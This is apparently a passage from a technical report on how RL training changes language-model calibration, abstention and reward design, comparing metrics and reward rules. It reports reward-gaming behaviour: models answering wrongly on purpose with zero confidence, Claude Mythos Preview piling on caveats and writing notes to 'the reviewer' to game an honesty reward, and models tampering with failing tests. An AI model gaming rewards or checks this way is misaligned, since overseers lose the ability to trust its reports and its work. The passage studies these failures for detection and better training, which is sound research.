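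For outcomes that are years away, developers could use a chain of shorter predictions. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes asking a model to predict its own prediction at the next time step, then using that later prediction to set the reward. The last step uses the real outcome instead. For example, the reward for a 2027 forecast of an event in 2030 would be based on the model's 2028 forecast. Each reward then arrives after only a year, but until 2030 the rewards are only as good as the model's later forecasts. If every version of the model were too optimistic in the same way, the early forecasts could get high rewards for years before the real outcome revealed the error.

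## Measuring calibration before and after training

Inspecting the feedback can give a developer reason to expect overconfidence, but only a test can show whether the model became overconfident. The developer should save a copy of the model just before RL and compare its calibration with the trained version's, because a model that is overconfident after RL may have been just as overconfident before it.

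The model should answer the same questions before and after training, with the same prompt, sampling settings and answer checker. None of the questions should have appeared in training. They should include questions both similar to and different from the training tasks, since calibration can improve on one kind while getting worse on the other.

### Reading a model's confidence

There are three common ways to measure how confident a model is in an answer.

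- *Token probability* uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them together gives the probability of the whole output.
- *Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model gives when asked, such as "80%" or "almost certain".
- *Agreement between samples* is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer when the model gets the same question many times.

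Token probability depends on wording as well as on the answer. Suppose a model has two equally likely ways to word the same answer, so each full output has half the probability of the answer. If training makes the model always use one of them, the probability of that output doubles, even though the model gives the answer no more often. RL often makes outputs less varied, so token probability can rise for this reason alone.

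Counting only the final answer's tokens doesn't fix the problem for a model that reasons first. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that such a model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer it then writes down.

Agreement avoids the wording problem if the developer groups answers by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and often used another language model to group them, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. But this takes 50 times as much sampling, and users normally see only one response. Stated confidence takes little compute and is visible to users, but training can change it like any other text.

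### Four ways to score it

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 answers and 60% confidence to the other 50, and 30 answers in each group are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy within groups of similar confidence, often ten of them:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. The model's ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6|, or 0.15.

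*Positive calibration error* (PCE) counts only the groups where confidence is higher than accuracy, so it measures overconfidence alone. In this example it is also 0.15. If the model had given the second half 30% confidence, ECE would have doubled to 0.30, but PCE would have stayed at 0.15 because the new error is underconfidence.

The *Brier score* is the average of (q − a)², where q is the confidence in an answer and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is 28.5, so the Brier score is 0.285.

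*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence distinguishes them no better than chance.

The table compares this model with three others that also get 60 of 100 answers right. Lower is better for every score except AUROC.

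| Confidence and results | ECE | PCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 answers (30 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all 100 (60 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on 50 (45 right), 80% on 50 (15 right) | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.279 | 0.81 |

The model that always outputs 60% has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but it is no more useful than the forecaster who says "20%" every morning. The model that outputs 99% or 80% has the worst ECE in the table, but its confidence is still useful. Relabeling its 99% as 90% and its 80% as 30% would make it as good as the model above it. Relabeling can't help a model that always outputs the same confidence, so a fall in AUROC is harder to repair than a rise in ECE.

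ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy from 40% to 63%, its ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.37, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Chance also adds to ECE on a short test. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 30 questions, all with 50% confidence, its ECE will average about 0.07, compared with about 0.01 on 1,000 questions.

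### Chatbots trained on human preferences

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and less so afterward, according to *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, a Calibration Ledger web page summarizing the result. Token probability is a suitable measure of confidence on these questions because each answer is a single letter, so the probability doesn't depend on how the answer is worded.

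Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, likewise found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama-70B, an open model. They then tested how well calibrated chatbots were when asked to state their confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement between ten samples. Asking for several guesses before the confidence often improved calibration. With four guesses instead of one, GPT-4's ECE on science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. But Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than agreement between samples on the science questions, with an ECE of 0.265 against 0.216.

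These results suggest that RLHF can damage one measure of confidence more than another. They don't show that RLHF improved stated confidence, because the researchers compared methods on finished chatbots and didn't ask earlier versions to state their confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. Versions trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

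One proposed explanation for why base models are well calibrated is that miscalibration makes text prediction worse. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict better by shifting some of that probability elsewhere, and training should make such an easy improvement. This should work only if the model can predict roughly which answers it is likely to give. Training to maximize a reward doesn't create this pressure toward calibration.

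The instruction-following models had been through several kinds of training, so the broad comparison can't isolate the effect of any one kind. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer with a smaller comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate good answers, and a version then also trained on human preferences. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. It was trained with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

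However, base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems were underconfident by this measure. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but agreement is only 60%. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it.

### Training on checkable answers

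For RLVR, the experiment in which Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO provides a direct before-and-after comparison. The researchers tested the model on five sets of competition and textbook-style problems, using both token probability and stated confidence. The averages were:

| | Token probability: before | Token probability: after | Stated confidence: before | Stated confidence: after |
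|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The paper's main evidence that RLVR worsens overconfidence is the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. Its text attributes these values to the 2024 AIME competition, but its table lists them as averages over all five tests and gives 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME.

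The reported PCE values also don't match the paper's formula. PCE includes only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. Yet it is larger in several places, including AIME after training, where ECE is 0.370. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The other results are more mixed. ECE fell under both measures of confidence, and PCE fell for stated confidence. On AIME, token confidence rose by about ten points but accuracy rose by 15, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed. That test has only 30 problems. Sampling several answers to each reduces some of the noise, but not the noise from having so few problems. Some of the rise in token probability may come from more uniform wording.

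The fall in AUROC may be the more worrying result, because after training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a pass-or-fail reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After training, they asked the model to state its confidence on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

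| | HotpotQA: before | HotpotQA: after | Other questions: before | Other questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Training appeared to improve calibration on HotpotQA and worsen it on the other questions, so a developer who tested only one set would reach a conclusion that depended on which set they chose. The model's confidence changed in much the same way on both. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence before training was at most about 93% on either set. After training, all the scores match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by even more than confidence, and it rose on the other questions because accuracy hardly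 changed.

The trained model still had some information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, the probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, even though its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A reward that also scores the stated confidence can make that confidence reflect some of this information.

### Declining to answer

All these scores require each question to have a right answer, but some questions don't have one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of someone who asks how much medicine to give a dog and gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A good answer would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

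Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack essential details. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting all but the final sentence of an ordinary problem. A language model judged whether each response abstained, which included expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

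Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. This is weak evidence about RL because both learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training it to imitate good answers and then training it on preferences mostly made it better at abstaining, except on questions that lacked details. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, made it worse at abstaining.

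In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) also compared models before and after RL. They trained four small models on about 40,000 answerable competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model got no reward for saying "I don't know". On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. In one problem, the researchers had deleted the fact that a list of consecutive numbers began with 1. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

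The four models rarely declined even before training, so their rates had little room to fall. Shi and colleagues also counted a response as declining only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know". The prompt asked for that phrase, but a model that explained what was missing and then gave a conditional answer would still count as failing to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues used a broader definition and also found that models declined less often after RLVR, so the strict definition is less likely to explain the whole effect.

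The effect depends heavily on the training questions. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the same Qwen model declined 85% of the time. RL can evidently teach a model to decline, but not if training never rewards declining.

A model can stop declining to answer questions without becoming more confident in its answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. The problem may therefore be partly that models don't tell users about their doubts, which an auditor can check by comparing the reasoning with the final answer.

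### Why reasoning models can do better

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, asking each to choose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042 and the chat version had 0.129, although their accuracy was almost the same.

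The researchers credit "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives and revisits earlier steps. When they removed these parts from the Qwen model's reasoning, its ECE on the trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Three examples of slow thinking also improved the calibration of ordinary chat models. For one of them, GLM-4, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training.

Yoon and colleagues also report a large improvement when Qwen3 switches from ordinary to thinking mode, which would be good evidence because both modes use the same weights. However, their tables give identical results for Qwen3's thinking mode and for QwQ, a different model, so one set is probably a copying error. The experiment with examples is more reliable evidence for the same point.

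Several differences in design help explain why this study's results differ so much from the others'. Nakkiran and colleagues compared trained models with base models, which were well calibrated by their measure, while Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models that were already overconfident. The Qwen chat model put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the two highest confidence levels it used, centered on 85% and 95%. A reasoning model can easily improve on that and still be worse calibrated than the base model. Some of the reasoning models had also learned by imitation, so the study can't isolate the effect of RL.

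The amount of reasoning differs too. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a pass-or-fail reward wrote only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question on average, which leaves little room for slow thinking. Prompting it to analyze its uncertainty lowered ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that reasoning about confidence mattered less than reasoning about the question. RL may therefore have two opposing effects on stated confidence. A pass-or-fail reward does not reward a model for admitting doubt, but if training also teaches the model to explore alternatives, it may find good reasons for doubt. This would fit both results, though neither study tested it directly.

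The tasks also differ. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level on questions that had answers. In *AbstentionBench*, a model had to notice by itself that something was wrong with the question and say so. A model could do well on the first task and badly on the second. For example, it might report 60% confidence when asked how sure it is, but give the dog's owner a definite dose when not asked.

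A developer should therefore test confidence in the form that users will see. For a chatbot that never shows a number, the developer should check whether it expresses doubt without being asked and declines impossible requests. If software uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to call in a person, AUROC matters most, because the software has to identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

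Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the best current ones, and their results differ on the effect of model size. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' advantage in stating confidence grew with size. If both trends continue, larger reasoning models will get better at saying how sure they are when asked, but no better at recognizing questions they shouldn't answer.

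## Choosing a reward that pays for accurate confidence

When tests show that training has made a model overconfident, the reward is a likely cause. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however unsure the test-taker is. They compare language models to students who guess on a multiple-choice exam because a blank scores no better than a mistake.

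Many benchmarks also give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked. A developer who corrects the training reward may therefore get a model that is more honest but scores lower than competing models.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

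p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above 0 only when p is above t. The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average value of answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The model should answer at the two lower thresholds and abstain at the two higher ones. (The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

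Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks, but it also works as a training reward. In a GRPO group of eight attempts, with one right answer, three "I don't know" responses and four wrong answers, pass-or-fail rewards give the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly. Under the rule with t = 0.75, the right answer has an advantage of +1.44, each "I don't know" has +0.83 and each wrong answer has −0.98.

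People disagree about how cautious a model should be. Stating the threshold in the prompt allows one model to do best at every level of caution. Without a stated threshold, the model has to use a single level, which will be wrong for some uses.

A single fixed threshold teaches a model little about degrees of confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentives as t = 0.5. When they then told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 from pass-or-fail training. Under this reward, a model should answer whether it is 55% or 95% likely to be right, so it has no incentive to distinguish the two. Damani and colleagues add that a model that learns to abstain may stop attempting hard questions and so never get better at them.

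### How pass-or-fail training can end in certainty

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of pass-or-fail training. For a single prompt, a policy's accuracy is the total probability it assigns to correct outputs. They conclude that the most accurate policy puts all its probability on one correct output, an outcome they call *mode collapse*. They assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to its outputs and that the training objective includes no bonus for variety.

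The proof shows only that the reward permits collapse onto one output, not that it requires it. Accuracy is a linear function of the probabilities, so some best policy puts all its probability on one output, but others may be equally good. If two outputs are both right, a policy that gives each 50% is also 100% accurate. Training may still drift toward collapse, because the more common of two right outputs appears in more groups and gets reinforced more often.

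A collapsed policy isn't overconfident on the prompt it trained on, because it is both certain and right. Ma and colleagues explain overconfidence by arguing that a model's output probabilities change smoothly as the prompt changes, but correctness can change abruptly, for instance when someone alters one number in a mathematics problem. The model may then be nearly certain of an answer that no longer fits. If this explanation is right, the overconfidence should appear mostly on new questions, and more in token probabilities than in stated confidence.

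### When the algorithm distorts a good reward

Developers can reward forecasts with a *proper scoring rule* instead of a pass-or-fail reward. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Examples include the Brier score and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. But a proper score won't ensure calibration if the training algorithm changes it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced severe overconfidence to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

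Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the attempts in a group forecast 70%, the other half forecast 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 90%, without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
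| Advantage of 90%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The honest forecast earns more on average because the 90% forecast loses heavily when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that heavy loss the same size as the small gain when the event does happen. The 90% forecast then does better on average, only because the event happens more often than not.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated events in 20 categories, each with its own fixed probability, using the log score as the reward. GRPO learned to give the lowest available forecast, 1%, for every category with a probability below 50%, and the highest, 99%, for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when it didn't divide by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory data to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The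 ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and another algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation were also well calibrated. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% was almost the same for every algorithm, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the division makes an update behave as if each outcome's probability were proportional to

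true probability / standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs

In the 70% example, the standard deviations are 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, so dividing by them makes the update behave as if the event had a 90% chance. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on events from Polymarket, dividing by the standard deviation made its forecasts too extreme. Its probability scores got worse, but how often its top choice was right didn't change significantly.

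Inspecting the feedback alone would not have revealed a problem in these experiments, because the outcomes were real or correctly simulated and every forecast received a proper score. To predict overconfidence, an auditor also has to examine how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Turtel and colleagues had also found that ordinary GRPO pushed news forecasts toward 0 or 100%, and Damani and colleagues followed them in leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

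### Adding a confidence score to the reward

A model answering a question chooses its own answer, unlike a forecaster, who can't choose which event to forecast. The model can therefore cheat by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model with the Brier score as its only reward, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which was perfectly calibrated because the answers were always wrong.

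Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), keeps the reward for correctness and subtracts the squared error in confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

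The last term is zero when q equals p, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward, p². For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives only 0.20. Because p² rises with p, an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward when its confidence is stated accurately.

This depends on the balance between the two parts. If the reward subtracts twice the squared error, an honest answer earns

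p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

At p = 0.25 this is −0.125, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The table gives the average reward for an honest answer under four rewards. That wrong answer earns 0 under all four, so it earns more than an honest one wherever the table shows a negative number.

| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and log score |
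|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.090 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 25% | −0.188 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 50% | −0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 75% | −0.188 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 90% | −0.090 | 0.810 | 0.720 | 0.575 |

### Confidence reward hacking

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term *confidence reward hacking* for this strategy of answering wrongly on purpose so that low confidence will be accurate. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They found that a reward gives no incentive to hack confidence if it meets three conditions.

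- The slopes of f and g satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c, which makes honest confidence the best choice.
- This shared ratio is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer is worth at least as much as a wrong one.

RLCR passes all three conditions. Both ratios equal −2, and right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. The doubled version fails only the last condition, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A plain pass-or-fail reward technically passes too, since its slopes are zero. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but it also doesn't encourage honest confidence.

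Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. If the model states its confidence before learning the threshold, the examiner can count the answer when the confidence is above the threshold and treat it as "I don't know" otherwise. Averaging the resulting scores over many thresholds always gives a reward that meets the three conditions. RLCR is the average when the threshold t has a density of 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones. Because RLCR applies the rule across all thresholds, it can teach degrees of confidence, which a single threshold can't.

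In their experiments, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several sets of questions. One was a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, where the questions missing relevant paragraphs were harder. The resulting accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
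| Correctness and twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it was giving up where it was least likely to succeed. Some models trained with hackable rewards answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The doubled Brier term favors that response on any question where the model has less than a 50% chance of being right, including many that it could have got right, though a user might welcome it when the evidence is missing.

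Models didn't always hack a reward that gave them an incentive to. Both hackable rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on the DeepMath mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier term did almost no harm on another set, BigMath, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. Damani and colleagues saw a similar contrast with the log score. The model gave up on nearly every question in a toy task of predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution, but its accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, close to RLCR's 62.1%. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when hacking appears. It probably depends partly on how often the policy happens to give up early in training.

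### Leaning toward caution

Some errors in confidence do more harm than others, and developers can choose a reward that penalizes the more harmful ones more heavily. RLCR penalizes overstating and understating confidence equally. Tan and colleagues built a range of rewards that all meet their conditions but penalize these errors differently.

The most cautious reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. Compared with stating 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by about 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. Under RLCR, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. The pass-or-fail reward, at the other extreme, penalizes neither.

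Across three small models, rewards nearer the cautious end generally produced less overconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a high rate of badly formatted answers. Training with a cautious reward didn't necessarily make a model underconfident. On BigMath, for example, both RLCR's reward and the most cautious one produced well-calibrated models.

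Training can still go badly when the reward meets the conditions, because the theory describes which policy gets the most reward, not whether training will reach it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33.1% with the most cautious reward, compared with 53.1% when the reward depended only on correctness.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on HotpotQA and another on mathematics. They compared each with a version trained on pass-or-fail rewards, using questions like those in training as well as other question sets.

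| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: pass-or-fail | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: pass-or-fail | ECE: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which couldn't have happened if the model had simply given every answer the same well-chosen confidence score. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38, but it worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where ECE was 0.23 instead of 0.36.

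The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Most of the benefit seems to come from the reward rather than the analysis, because telling the model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09, and asking the pass-or-fail model for the same analysis barely helped.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to them that couldn't all be right. A reward that scores confidence corrects a fault in the feedback, but it can't make the training questions more like the ones users will ask.

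### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue against combining accuracy and calibration in one reward. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident attempts are more often right, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. In that case, making right attempts more common also makes confident attempts more common, which raises average confidence when it should fall.

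Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts, with 95% confidence in the right ones and 80% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 89%. If training raises accuracy to 70% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 90.5%, as the proof predicts, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 29 points to 20.5. The proof doesn't account for this improvement because it holds the accuracy target fixed when deriving how to change confidence. The conflict also depends on each attempt keeping its confidence, but a model trained with RLCR can learn to state lower confidence after the same answer.

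*Decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO) splits each output into an answer and a confidence statement. It computes the advantage for the answer's tokens from correctness alone, and the advantage for the confidence statement's tokens from calibration alone. The target for confidence is a weighted average of the share of the group's attempts that were right and this attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Including the group makes the target less noisy, since a single result is weak evidence of whether a stated confidence of 70% was reasonable.

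On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's average results with stated confidence were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Pass-or-fail GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, the result Ma and colleagues emphasize, but RLCR lowered it by nearly as much. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR here is in accuracy. RLCR also lost accuracy on programming problems, scoring 26.7% on one benchmark where GRPO scored 32.0% and DCPO 31.4%. Ma and colleagues' experiment removing the separation from DCPO is better evidence for their idea than their proof is. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

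An experiment by Damani and colleagues is evidence for the opposite view. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence statement. It kept 62.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that pass-or-fail training may have made the model a poor starting point for the second stage. DCPO wouldn't have this problem because it trains for correctness and confidence together.

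Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 87.5% for right attempts and 37.5% for wrong ones. Stating 75%, the actual accuracy, misses the target by 18.75 points on average, but stating 87.5% misses by only 12.5. The reward therefore favors some overconfidence, even though DCPO was fairly well calibrated in practice. A developer could keep the separation and use the squared distance, which would make 75% the best choice.

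### Rewarding caveats

All these methods score confidence stated as a number, but chatbots usually express doubt in words. A fixed bonus for adding caveats fails for the same reason as a fixed penalty for hedging. The model gets the same bonus however likely its answer is to be right, so it would add caveats to everything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during RL training, Claude Mythos Preview kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, including on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning these habits.

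Hedging is a weak sign that an answer is wrong, even when nobody rewards it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models, without being asked, hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

A better reward would give a correct answer a lower score if it carried a caveat. For example, a developer could treat a plain answer as a claim of 90% confidence and a hedged one as a claim of 50%, then score both with RLCR. A plain answer would score 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong, and a hedged one 0.75 or −0.25. Hedging would then raise the average reward only when the answer had less than a 70% chance of being right, so a model that hedged everything would lose reward on the answers more likely than that to be right.

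## Measuring how often a trained model exploits its grader

A model can report its confidence accurately and still delete a failing test, so developers have to measure reward hacking separately from calibration. Reward hacking is harder to measure because no answer key shows which attempts were honest, and an exploit that works looks like a success. As with calibration, developers should run the same tests on a copy of the model saved before RL.

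### Ways to catch an exploit

One method is to give the model tasks that it can't pass honestly. Suppose the instructions are to write a function that rounds prices down, but the test passes only if the function rounds them up. No program can satisfy both, so a model that passes has gone against the instructions or tampered with the test, and nobody has to judge whether the pass was honest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 set of coding tasks built this way. But the results only show what a model does when honest work can't succeed. Exploits help most in that situation, so a model that exploits half of all impossible tasks may rarely exploit ordinary ones.

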